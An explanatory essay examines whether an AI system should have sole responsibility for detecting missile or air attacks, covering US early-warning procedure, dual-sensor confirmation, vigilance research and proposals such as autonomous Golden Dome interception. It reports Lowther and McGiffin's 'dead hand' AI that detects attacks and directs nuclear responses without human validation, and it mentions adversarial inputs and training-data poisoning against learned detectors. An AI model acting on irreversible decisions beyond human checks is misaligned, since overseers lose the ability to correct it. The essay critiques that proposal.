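# Should an AI Have Sole Responsibility for Detecting a Missile or Air Attack?

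## How an attack is detected, and what sole responsibility would mean

An early warning system is the set of sensors, computers, communication links and duty crews that report a missile or air attack while it is under way. Russia and the United States run the largest systems, which date from the Cold War. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a simpler network in China, and command hubs close to the political centre in India and Pakistan. In American usage, early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which also covers planning, consultation among leaders and the sending of orders. Outsiders know the American system in some detail because the government has released documents and former officers have written about it.

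Detecting an attack is a separate step from deciding who may respond and with what. An AI system would have sole responsibility for detection if its report settled whether an attack was happening and nothing independent could confirm or overrule it. Supporters hope this would make detection faster and reduce human mistakes. Others would use AI as one check among several. A third group would keep machine-learning software out of warning systems and ask governments to stop acting on warnings alone, so that a mistaken report would have fewer consequences.

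### One launch, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a timetable for a Russian missile attack on the United States. The times are unofficial estimates by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later campaigned for disarmament.

An American satellite detects the infrared glow of a missile's exhaust about one minute after launch. The missile's engine burns for four to seven minutes. The satellite is part of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that SBIRS satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, high enough to move with the Earth's rotation and observe the same region continuously.

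The satellite then sends its data to the ground. Much of what outsiders know about this step comes from Strategic Instruction 534-16, the missile warning rules that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director published the text with an analysis in July 2026. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, cautions that later rules may have replaced the instruction and that some of the equipment has probably changed, but he thinks the basic design still holds. In that design, relay stations in Colorado, in England and on Guam bring in the signals, and a control station at Buckley, in Colorado, combines the data from several satellites into event reports.

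The reports go to warning teams at STRATCOM, at the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together. On Blair's timetable, the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must give an initial confidence level of none, medium or high by the fourth minute. If it is medium or high, officers notify the president between the fourth and ninth minutes and connect whichever advisers they can reach. At nine or ten minutes, the commander of STRATCOM describes the threat and the response options. Ground radars pick up the missiles only between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. The warning teams can then confirm the attack, and computers revise their predictions of where the warheads will fall. The president has until about the seventeenth minute to choose, and the first warheads land about ten minutes later.

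The president learns of the attack, and may have heard the options, before any radar has confirmed it. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) also allows that SBIRS data alone might be enough to wake the president. (Hays is not the Hayes of the Nautilus Institute.) He estimates 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental missile, but only a few minutes for a missile from a nearby submarine or for some hypersonic weapons. During that time officers hold a series of conferences over secure lines. Participants in the earliest weigh the warning data. If the evidence grows stronger, the president and senior commanders join a missile attack conference, and participants in a last conference oversee the sending of orders.

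Aircraft and cruise missiles don't fit this timetable well. A bomber takes hours to arrive and leaves no rocket plume, so detecting it depends mostly on radar. NORAD must warn of aircraft as well as missiles, but STRATCOM's instruction deals mainly with missiles. Cruise missiles are even harder to detect. Blair expects that stealthy ones fired from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets, and better software cannot detect a weapon that no sensor has registered.

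### Detection, discrimination, notification, assessment

STRATCOM divides the work, most of which people would ordinarily call "detection", into three roles. Detection is picking out an event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, from the background. The instruction's examples of background are aurora, solar glare, interference and satellites already known to be in orbit. Discrimination is analysing features such as location and direction of flight to separate events that threaten US interests from those that do not. Notification is sending both results to command centres, by voice or from computer to computer, with enough detail about who, what, when and where for someone to act.

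Crews spend much of an ordinary day on discrimination. Hayes reports that crews at Buckley see six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift, and that recent wars have involved hundreds in a day. All of those are real launches, and a crew that detected every one would still fail at its job if it could not tell which, if any, was heading for North America.

After notification, a commander makes an assessment, which is a formal judgment on whether the attack is real. The instruction refers to events "assessed as YES". NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America, regional commanders report on attacks in their own areas, and STRATCOM's commander steps in when the responsible command cannot make the assessment. An AI system with sole responsibility would hold the three warning roles and, in effect, the assessment role too, because the commander could still issue the assessment but would have no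 independent way to check the system's output.

### Why heat and radar are different evidence

The main technical safeguard in this chain is dual phenomenology. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), an Institute for Defense Analyses study requested by Congress, explains that signals of an attack on the United States count as a viable threat only when two independent sources, working on different physical principles, confirm the event. These sources are normally infrared satellites and radars.

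An infrared sensor on a satellite passively detects the heat a missile gives off, and it loses the missile soon after the engine burns out. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes from solid objects. Because it is on the ground, it cannot detect the missile until the missile climbs above its horizon. The satellite shows the crew that something very hot has risen from a certain place, and the radar shows that a solid object is on a path that will end at a certain place. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can look like a plume, but it returns no echo on a ballistic path. Space debris can return an echo, but it has no plume. Natural causes would therefore produce a matching false alarm on both sensors only if two unrelated accidents happened to agree in place and time. If the satellites report a salvo and the radars detect nothing ten minutes later, the crew has strong grounds for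 calling the report false.

Two sensors of the same kind provide weaker confirmation than two of different kinds. STRATCOM wants "stereo" coverage for theatre warning, with two infrared satellites observing the same plume from different angles. This locates the missile in three dimensions. It should also expose most sun glints, since a reflection that dazzles one satellite will usually miss the other. However, a large fire or an explosion gives off heat in every direction, so a second infrared satellite would only detect the same heat as the first.

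Dual phenomenology has limits besides the late arrival of the radar data. STRATCOM rates a sensor system "green" when it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area, so part of the area may lack one of the two kinds of evidence even when the system is rated green. More important for the argument about AI, dual phenomenology does not protect against faults that occur after the two data streams are combined. If both streams feed the same computer, a fault in that computer can show the crew a consistent picture of an attack that neither sensor has reported.

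### Two standards of warning

How certain a warning must be depends on how people will use it. Strategic warning reaches national leaders and bears on nuclear decisions, so STRATCOM requires information that is "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous", because there is little room for error. Theatre warning is for regional forces that may have to survive a shorter-range missile. Flight times are brief, so commanders have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning. They want reports as fast as possible and accept that more of them will be false. "Assured" here means that the troops will hear in time, although the warning itself is less certain than an "unambiguous" one.

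Soldiers who take shelter after a false theatre warning lose a few minutes, but a false strategic warning could lead to a nuclear launch. STRATCOM concedes that every warning role produces some anomalous reports, and that its staff can adjust the rate but never eliminate it. A detector set to report faint or brief signals will miss fewer real launches but raise more false alarms. Theatre and strategic warning differ partly in how they set this trade-off.

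The same satellites and control station also supply both theatre and strategic warning, and the instruction lists reporting a theatre missile as a strategic event, or the reverse, among the errors to expect. Hayes worries that a regional mistake could spread quickly to the global system. He also scorns the word "unambiguous". Real information is normally degraded, he argues, and a design that assumes otherwise is likely to be "misleading if not delusional". An automated detector increases the temptation to assume clear information, because its makers can always have it return a yes or no, however doubtful the signals were. A machine that has worked well for warning troops has met only the easier of the two standards.

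### What is new about a learned detector

Computers have sorted warning signals since the 1950s. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), built to defend against Soviet bombers, was one of the first computer networks. It turned radar returns into aircraft tracks and linked warning to the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), complete in 1961, used radars to detect missiles and computers to calculate where an object on a ballistic path would land. The infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program followed from 1970. Computers on the ground had to separate rocket plumes from other hot or bright sources, because no crew could have watched the raw signals from half a planet. By 2011, STRATCOM's definition of detection allowed for a notification generated and released by "the sensor system and or operator".

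An AI detector would differ from a conventional filter in where its rules come from. Engineers write a conventional filter by hand. They might specify that a source counts as a possible launch if it is above a certain brightness, lasts more than a set number of seconds and moves in a certain way. Other engineers can read the rule, dispute the numbers and, after a false alarm, find the step that produced it. A learned detector gets its rules from example data. Its developers collect recordings, label them "launch" or "no launch", and adjust a very large number of internal values until the program's answers match the labels. The detector may use patterns that nobody would have thought to write down, such as a weak combination of cues spread over several sensors. But its developers cannot tell in advance how it will respond to a signal unlike its examples, and there are no recordings of real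 large-scale attacks for it to learn from.

This strains the way the United States approves warning equipment. Hays describes the certification of SBIRS as a formal process to ensure that the system will perform exactly as intended, even in extreme crisis. He treats it as an open question how nuclear surety (the military's term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons) can survive once machine learning helps combine the data.

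Sensor fusion, or combining data from different sensors, is also where Saltini and colleagues expect AI to enter strategic warning. They think it would reduce false positives and speed up confirmation. This is an inference from official statements and published research, not evidence that such a system is in service, but it is plausible because reconciling many streams of imperfect data is tedious for people and suits software. Fusion is also where a learned system would most change the structure of warning. Dual phenomenology keeps heat and radar data separate so that crews can check one against the other. If they receive only the fused result, they can no longer see when the sensors disagree.

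### Four things "sole" can mean

An arrangement can rest on a single support in several ways, and it can do so in one respect and not in the others.

A country may have only one kind of sensor. This would be true of a country that relied on infrared satellites alone, no matter how many it owned. The United States relies on one kind of sensor briefly during the first ten minutes of Blair's timetable. It may do so for longer on some southern approaches because, as Hays notes, it has decommissioned the south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia.

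A warning system may use two physical methods to detect an attack but have only one processing system. Satellites and radars could all work perfectly and send their data to one program, which makes the only judgment about whether an attack is under way. Hays describes plans that come close to this, in which AI would fuse data from sensors of different types and nationalities working as a single network.

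A report can pass from computer to command centre without anyone at a warning desk having looked at it, and STRATCOM's definition of notification already includes computer-to-computer messages. In the strategic chain, though, human analysts also interpret the data. Chambers and colleagues list this as the first check on a false alarm, ahead of dual phenomenology and the threat conference. The analysts can consider things that no missile sensor measures, such as whether the two countries are in a crisis.

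Sole responsibility could also mean having no fallback when the warning system fails. If the data lines or the main computers fail, American sensor crews can read their data to the warning centre by voice in a set format. A country that had retired the crews who know how to do this would have no fallback, even if it normally used two kinds of sensor and a careful human check.

The question of sole responsibility concerns an arrangement with one sensor channel, one processing system and no human validation, so that nobody can check the machine's result against anything else. A standby crew that takes over when the machine fails protects the country against an outage, but not against a machine that is running normally and is wrong. Adding sensors does not remove sole responsibility if they all feed the same program. A detector that reads heat and radar together still has it if the combined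 result is all that anyone receives. A learned detector, however advanced, does not have sole responsibility if its alarms go to a crew that has its own radar display and the authority to reject them.

### Why detection matters when people keep the decision

Giving an AI sole responsibility for detection would not allow it to launch weapons. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons and, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes, the president needs nobody's agreement to do so. But keeping the decision with a person does not by itself make it safe to automate detection, because that person has little time to decide and little information besides the warning.

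Time is short because US planning includes an option called launch under attack. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, defines it as the option to fire American land-based missiles after Russian missiles have left the ground but before they destroy their targets about thirty minutes later. Its purpose is to deny an attacker the hope of destroying the American missiles in their silos. Hays uses "launch under attack" only for a launch after the first explosions on US or allied territory, and calls the earlier option "launch on tactical warning."

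Better detection made launch on warning practical. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the BMEWS radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, enough for a rudimentary capability. The infrared satellites of the early 1970s made that capability more robust because, on Blair's figures, a satellite gives notice almost as soon as the missile is in the air. According to a history from 1968 that the National Security Archive (2019) released, Strategic Air Command, then in charge of the bombers and land-based missiles, already considered firing on warning the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. Launch on warning and launch under attack entered the war plans and official policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

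Estimates of how much time this leaves for thought differ. An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal, allows twenty-five minutes for detection, assessment, notification and decision, followed by five for the launch sequence. Lewis calculates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. Blair's timetable allows up to seven. None of these estimates leaves time to investigate how the sensors or their software reached their result, so the president has to accept it largely on trust.

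Chambers and colleagues argue that a warning does not lead automatically to a launch, because a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons and keep gathering information. This is a fair account of policy, since nothing in US procedure obliges a president to fire. Even if an assessment wrongly reported an attack, they see very few circumstances in which a massive strike with land-based missiles would be the logical response. They add that officers correctly identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision, and they judge the chance of a massive launch against no threat to be extremely low. But their confidence depends on the checks they describe: human analysts, two kinds of physical evidence, and a conference with several independent sources of information. Giving an AI sole responsibility would remove the first two and leave the conference with one source,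 so the record they cite does not apply to a machine working alone.

The same authors also describe the opposite error, in which a president cannot act in time when acting would have helped. A missed attack can cause this error. A false alarm at least leads to a conference, where somebody may notice that the report makes no sense. If the only detector reports nothing, nobody calls a conference, and the next instruments to register the attack may be those the United States keeps in orbit to record nuclear explosions.

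## The case for giving detection to the machine

The argument for giving an AI sole responsibility rests mostly on what people do badly. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. People are bad at watching for rare events, even when they are well trained.
2. Modern sensors produce more data than crews can read.
3. New weapons leave less time between launch and impact.
4. Every person in the warning chain adds delay and another chance of error.
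5. A machine can become accurate enough to do the job without them.

The conclusion is that the machine should detect attacks alone, while people keep the decision on how to respond.

The argument in this section is a reconstruction. Generals, officials, contractors and academics defend some of its premises, but nobody appears to explicitly defend its conclusion that an AI should have sole responsibility for detection. Most want software that works alongside crews and other sensors. Those who want to remove people from the process are usually talking about shooting missiles down rather than telling a government that it is under attack.

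### Watching for something that almost never happens

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more echoes they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on the alertness of tank crews and similar teams, describes his experiments as the first systematic attempt to study vigilance in the laboratory.

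Mackworth published his results in 1948, and Shalev (2022) describes the experiment's design in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and the volunteers had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

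Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Volunteers who took the break recovered completely. A telephone call halfway through also revived performance, but warning people to be especially alert during a supposed danger period made no difference. Other laboratories have found the same decline many times, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, reproduces results from three laboratories. Detections fell from about 85 to 75 per cent in one, and from around 70 per cent to little more than 50 in the other two.

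The signals in those three studies came about 30 times an hour. People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer, so someone waiting for an attack that may never come would presumably do worse.

Psychologists still disagree about why tired observers miss signals. The observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background. Or they may perceive signals as well as before but want more evidence before reporting them, in which case false reports should fall along with correct ones. The Dalhousie review adds that some observers may stop paying attention for a while. A machine has none of these problems, since its threshold for reporting stays where its engineers set it.

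Mackworth's experiment is good evidence for letting a machine do the watching, but computers have already sorted warning signals for decades. It is weaker evidence against the crews who check the results. Crews at Buckley see real launches even on quiet shifts, so launches are not rare for them. Mackworth's volunteers also had to notice a small change without a prompt, whereas a crew checking an alarm knows when to look and what to look at. Where long watches are a problem, his experiment suggests shorter shifts as a simple remedy.

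Defenders of automation can reply that vigilance also lapses when people supervise automated equipment and wait for it to malfunction, a point for which *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites the psychologist Parasuraman. This weakens the human check against missed attacks, because nothing prompts the crew to look and they must notice the miss unaided, like the subjects in Mackworth's experiment. A false alarm, however, gets the crew's attention. People are therefore a better safeguard against false alarms than against misses, although automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt) may weaken their check on false alarms too. But the remedy for a missed attack would be a second sensor or a second program, and an AI with sole responsibility would have neither.

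### More data than anyone reads

The North Warning System is a chain of 61 radars that runs from the Aleutian Islands to Baffin Island. In July 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then the commander of NORAD, told reporters that about 98 per cent of its data had previously gone unanalysed, according to Defense Daily. He said a program called Pathfinder could now assess all of it by using machine learning on the raw radar data.

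Global News' *Past, present leaders of Norad back new data-driven defence technology* describes a demonstration in which NORAD connected Pathfinder to existing civil aviation radars. Pathfinder detected small unmanned aircraft that the older system had never been able to detect on its own. Brigadier-General Peter Fesler, NORAD's deputy director of operations, and Terrence O'Shaughnessy, its recently retired commander, wrote that such software finds patterns "not visible to human eyes".

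The 98 per cent figure measures how much data nobody had analysed, not how much of that data contained a threat. Most of it was presumably weather, birds, ordinary air traffic and empty sky. VanHerck was also arguing for money to modernise NORAD, and he did not point to an attack or intrusion that the old method had missed. Fesler contrasted the new software with computer systems from the 1980s, so much of the improvement came from replacing old automation rather than human readers. The radars are also used to detect aircraft and cruise missiles, so the figure is not evidence that the satellites and radars used for ballistic missiles have the same problem.

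Even if the figure is accurate, it supports AI assistance, not sole reliance on AI. VanHerck wanted the software's alert to direct another sensor, such as an imaging satellite, to take a closer look. He hoped this would give commanders days of extra notice to move forces or send a diplomatic message. Fesler stressed that the system had no power to make military decisions. Under this plan, the AI finds a faint signal that nobody would otherwise have examined, and other sensors and people then check it. Without that check, an alert would be much less useful, because software sensitive enough to detect small drones will also flag more things that are not threats.

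### Less time to look

Missiles long ago cut an attacker's travel time from hours to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that newer weapons are shortening it again. They quote an engineer at RAND, a research institute, who says a hypersonic cruise missile may arrive six minutes after launch. Hypersonic glide vehicles launch on a ballistic missile and then manoeuvre through the atmosphere, which can hide their target until the last few seconds. Slower cruise missiles fly low and take indirect routes to avoid radar.

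In Blair's timetable, warning teams have about three minutes to report their confidence after a satellite detects an intercontinental missile. Replacing them with a machine would therefore save at most about three of the roughly 27 minutes before the first warheads land, and it would not make radar confirmation come any sooner.

The case is much stronger for a missile that arrives in six minutes. If a satellite detected it after one minute and the crews took their usual three, the president would have two minutes left, whereas a machine working alone might leave nearly five. This is the best support for the time premise, but a government could gain the same minutes and still keep the crew's check. The machine could send its report at once, marked as unconfirmed, while the crew examined the data. Officers could move the president to safety or call the conference based on the first report,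 and cancel if the crew found a fault.

If five minutes is too short for a sound decision, automating detection does not solve the problem, and the same reasoning favours automating the response too, a conclusion Lowther and McGiffin accept. Faster processing would also help little against stealthy cruise missiles, which sensors may detect late or not at all.

Some of the boldest statements about speed concern missile defence. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025) is the transcript of an August 2025 event at which Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, discussed Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump has ordered. She says that no person will be in the loop or on it, because the timelines allow only "fully autonomous command and control". Her example is an interceptor chasing a hypersonic weapon. The interceptor has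 less than about seven seconds between its last update from outside and the moment when its own sensor has to find the target. An attacker would also send many missiles at once.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has made a similar case, citing a 90-second deadline. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described a Chinese hypersonic missile that a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes". The deadline is for intercepting the missile, not for warning of it. In a Senate exchange that The Cipher Brief reported in 2026, Michael explained that a space-based interceptor might hit the missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it releases decoys and several warheads.

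A mistaken interception and a false report of attack also have different consequences. Michael considers an autonomous interception low-risk because it happens in space, against an object that is already attacking. An interceptor fired at nothing wastes money, though an adversary who sees the launch might misread it. A false report of a nuclear attack, however, goes to someone who can order a nuclear response. Even interception does not always have to happen so quickly. At the same event as Porter, Michael Griffin, a former under secretary of defense, said that the defender has 10 or 20 minutes while a missile is in the middle of its flight, although the warhead is then near room temperature and may be surrounded by decoys.

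Porter would remove human validation but keep many sensors and processors, in a decentralised network that still works when whole parts of it fail. She expects the sensor data to be noisy and probably "spoofed" (falsified by an enemy), and she considers the problem of combining it "largely unsolved".

### The human as the weak point

SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025) quotes Patrick Biltgen of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large defence contractor, as saying, "The human is the weak point in the loop." Biltgen leads the company's work on AI for space, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. He was discussing Golden Dome, and he said that any "full auto mode" must first pass proper verification and validation. Dan Wald, the company's director of artificial intelligence, described a milder aim in the same month. He wanted to move people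 from "in the loop", where they must approve each step, to a supervisory role in which they would still act faster than they do now (Defense One, 2025).

The best-known recent example of human error in missile warning comes from Hawaii. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the state's emergency management agency sent the public a false warning by telephone and broadcast that a ballistic missile was on its way. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message that departed from the agency's script and included the words "This is not a drill." One warning officer believed it and sent a live alert. The agency took 38 minutes to correct the alert.

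The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the American public alert systems, investigated the false missile alert in Hawaii. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* attributes the alert to a combination of human error and inadequate safeguards. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the FCC's finding that the main human error was a failure to hear or understand that the exercise was a test. Poor software design also contributed. Radio World, a trade publication, reports that the investigators found that the program did not distinguish between test and live alerts, used the same log-in for both, and never displayed a distinctive message warning that the next click would alert the public.

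Supporters of automation can fairly use the Hawaii case to show that one person's misunderstanding can spread to a whole population in minutes. But it is a poor argument for automated detection, because the agency's job was to pass warnings on to the public, not to detect missiles. Even if a perfect detector at Buckley had reported no missile, the officer could still have sent the alert.

The episode also counts against relying on any single judge. TV Technology, another trade publication, reports the investigators' finding that other warning officers on duty recognised the message as an exercise, but the agency had no rule requiring the officer to ask one of them. Afterwards, according to MPR News (2018), the agency began requiring two qualified officers to validate every alert and test, giving supervisors advance notice of drills, and keeping a prepared text for cancelling a false alert.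 Instead of a second officer, it could have added a lock that prevented a live alert unless a military warning centre had reported a launch. The lock might have worked even better, because it would not have depended on someone hearing the recording correctly, but it would still have been a second check on the officer.

Delay is the more serious half of the premise, since a second officer does take time. Yet the American officers most eager for speed still want a person in the chain. At a panel covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman, who directs strategic plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, warned that without AI "we're going to lose". He also insisted on a human in the loop, because an AI is only as good as its data and nobody could otherwise tell whether the data had been corrupted. But an officer who receives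 only the machine's verdict can't detect corrupted data any better than the machine can, so Neuman's safeguard also needs a separate source of evidence to compare the data with.

### Accurate enough to work alone

The premises about attention, data, speed and error mostly compare people with machines. Justifying sole responsibility also requires comparing a machine working alone with the same machine subject to checks. A machine could detect attacks far better than any crew and still do better with a crew's help.

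A crew that can reject the machine's alarms is worth having if stopping false alarms prevents more harm than the crew causes by dismissing real attacks and delaying the response. A crew could fail this test if the machine almost never raised a false alarm, because most of the crew's rejections might then be mistakes, and removing the crew would improve the result. For the argument to work, "sufficiently accurate" has to mean accurate enough that this happens. The American record does not show whether crews would pass the test, because it contains false alarms that officers caught but no nuclear attack that they could have dismissed.

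The record of AI doesn't show that any machine has reached this standard either. Lowther and McGiffin point out that the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, whereas nuclear conflict offers no such practice. Porter concedes that there is little training data even for the narrower task of telling a warhead from a decoy. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* (2025) distinguishes "closed" problems from "open" ones. A closed problem gives the model all the information it needs and leaves room for error. Intercepting a missile soon after launch is an open problem, with incomplete information and very little room for error. The article therefore recommends using AI as modules within a larger system that doesn't depend on them alone.

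Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, raised the reliability objection during its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, arguing that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous ...". It was referring to weapons, and mostly to general-purpose models. A detector built and tested only to recognise missile launches might be much more reliable. According to Michael, Anthropic even offered to make an exception for the missile-defence scenario, though the company has disputed parts of his version of the talks.

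### Lowther, McGiffin and the "dead hand"

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked on nuclear strategy in US military education, come closest to defending sole responsibility. Their 2019 article begins with three other ways to deal with shrinking decision time. The United States could build forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate, such as missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could put its adversaries under the same time pressure by placing missiles close to them, in the hope that they would negotiate.

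Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option is an AI system that "detects, decides, and directs". The president would choose in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct forces to carry it out. Nobody would validate its finding, so it would have sole responsibility for detection. But it would also have authority to respond, which people would keep under the argument for automated detection. Lowther and McGiffin do not say that the system should rely on one kind of sensor.

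They are also less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They write that AI is "perhaps best poised to assist humans" in detecting an attack and choosing among planned options, and that this might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". They call AI "no panacea" and say its failures are numerous. Their main claim is that replacing old equipment with newer versions will not give presidents more time. They say whether the United States builds such a system or chooses another path is not their primary concern. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejected the proposal in the same journal less than a month later.

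The "dead hand" of the title is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Lowther and McGiffin believe Russia still operates. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

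Perimeter is therefore a poor precedent for automated early warning. It detected explosions that had already happened, not missiles in flight. Reflected sunlight can cause a satellite to report a false launch, but it does not shake the ground or raise the radiation level, so Perimeter's design avoided many of the false alarms that occur in early warning. It used several kinds of physical evidence and left the last step to a person. It also gave Soviet leaders less reason to act on an uncertain warning, because they could expect retaliation even if they waited and died. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that their system would differ significantly, since it would choose a response from "its own assessment of the inbound threat". It would therefore act on warning, before any explosion had confirmed an attack.

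Besides speed and accuracy, governments might want automation because it could make their threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz asked members of the British public, and later 117 Members of Parliament, to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO struck its forces. In the first of three experiments, people thought Russia about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out the threat if a computer would launch automatically than if President Putin would decide. The results suggest that an automated threat can seem more credible because nobody can back down, although the evidence across all three experiments was "somewhat inconsistent" and the researchers do not recommend building such systems. An AI that only detected attacks would not add this credibility, so a government that wanted it would have a reason to automate the launch as well.

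## The case for keeping other checks, and the case for not acting on warning at all

According to Hays, most analysts would limit AI in nuclear command to supporting roles. Others would keep machine-learning software out of early warning, or have presidents wait for proof of an attack before responding.

People who want to keep other checks oppose giving an AI sole responsibility because they expect it to be wrong sometimes and want another sensor or a person to catch the error. Those who oppose acting on warning at all also reject sole responsibility, but they doubt that any mix of sensors, software and people can be reliable enough to justify a nuclear launch within minutes.

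### AI as one check among several

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation, used properly, can process information faster, reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. Rule-based programs already help to run airliners and power plants, although they often perform badly in situations their programmers did not foresee. The authors considered learned systems too immature to operate without human control in nuclear operations. An enemy can craft inputs that cause such a system to make a confident mistake, or tamper with its training data so that it learns the wrong thing.

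AI has improved greatly since 2019, but both weaknesses remain. They appear again in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists and includes their background papers.

Hays's first recommendation is to put resilience and redundancy ahead of speed. He worries that faster software could lead officers to bypass the sensors meant to corroborate a first report. If a program reports an attack in the second minute, for example, officers may see no point in waiting until the tenth for radar. He wants systems that keep working, with some loss of performance, when a part fails. He also wants outsiders to audit the software and try to fool it.

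The choice between speed and survivability is a false one, as Hays says, only if the country can retaliate after absorbing an attack. When a missile comes from a nearby submarine, waiting for a second sensor may use up most of the warning time, so his advice depends on having forces that do not need to launch at once.

### Software that flags and people who confirm

In the simplest shared arrangement, software examines the data first and people decide what it means. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) describes how software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, look for odd sensor readings that might indicate a false alarm from faulty equipment, and help rule out false tracks. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program for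 the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. People would still decide whether a real launch was a threat, because that depends on political and military circumstances that the software may not be able to interpret.

Ruling out false tracks needs particular care. The crew can disagree with the program if it marks a track as doubtful and leaves it on the screen, but if the program deletes the track, the crew never learns that there was anything to check. A country could therefore have people confirm every alarm and still leave a machine solely responsible for deciding when there is nothing to report.

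People also have to be willing to overrule the software. In a background paper for the 2025 workshop, Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, argues that people may be unlikely to contradict an AI that reports a nuclear launch, and that they would probably have no time to verify its report independently.

The workshop's participants nevertheless listed early warning among the "low-stakes" uses of AI. They meant older, rule-based software that merges data from different streams, so the label does not apply to a learned detector. They also concluded that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and human oversight is difficult. A learned detector for nuclear attack meets all three conditions.

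Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who has worked for the Joint Staff, is less worried. In a background paper for a second workshop, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he calls the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk from today's semi-automated assessment, but he gives no figures. He is discussing software that combines infrared and radar data with records of past launches, and perhaps with intelligence on an enemy's readiness, and his comparison does not cover a machine whose report nobody can check.

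A shared role could also turn into sole responsibility without anyone deciding that it should. If a crew has agreed with the software every day for ten years, its members may stop looking at the radar display, and someone may then propose removing the crew to save money. The Federation of American Scientists recommends "firebreaks" against this drift, which would prevent an agency from moving a tool from a supporting task to a riskier one without a new review, tests and authorisation. Participants in the 2026 workshop also wanted evaluators to test the people and the software together, since a program that does well alone may still mislead its users.

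### Software that may only raise doubts

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes nearly the opposite job for AI, with an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alert was false and present reasons for restraint. Its developers could train it on past false alerts and equipment failures. He thinks AI can add little to the speed of American warning, which is already highly automated, and that commanders need more help resisting an alarm when they are afraid.

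Sankaran draws on two cases from 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reported a satellite alarm as false partly because of "a funny feeling" in his gut. Leonard Perroots, an American general, advised against raising US readiness when parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise. A presidential advisory board later called that decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Sankaran's algorithm would give such officers a better basis for their decisions than instinct.

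Taken strictly, his idea means the software may be used to question an alarm but never to raise one. It could not start a false alarm, because other equipment or people would have to report an attack first. For the same reason, it could never be the only detector.

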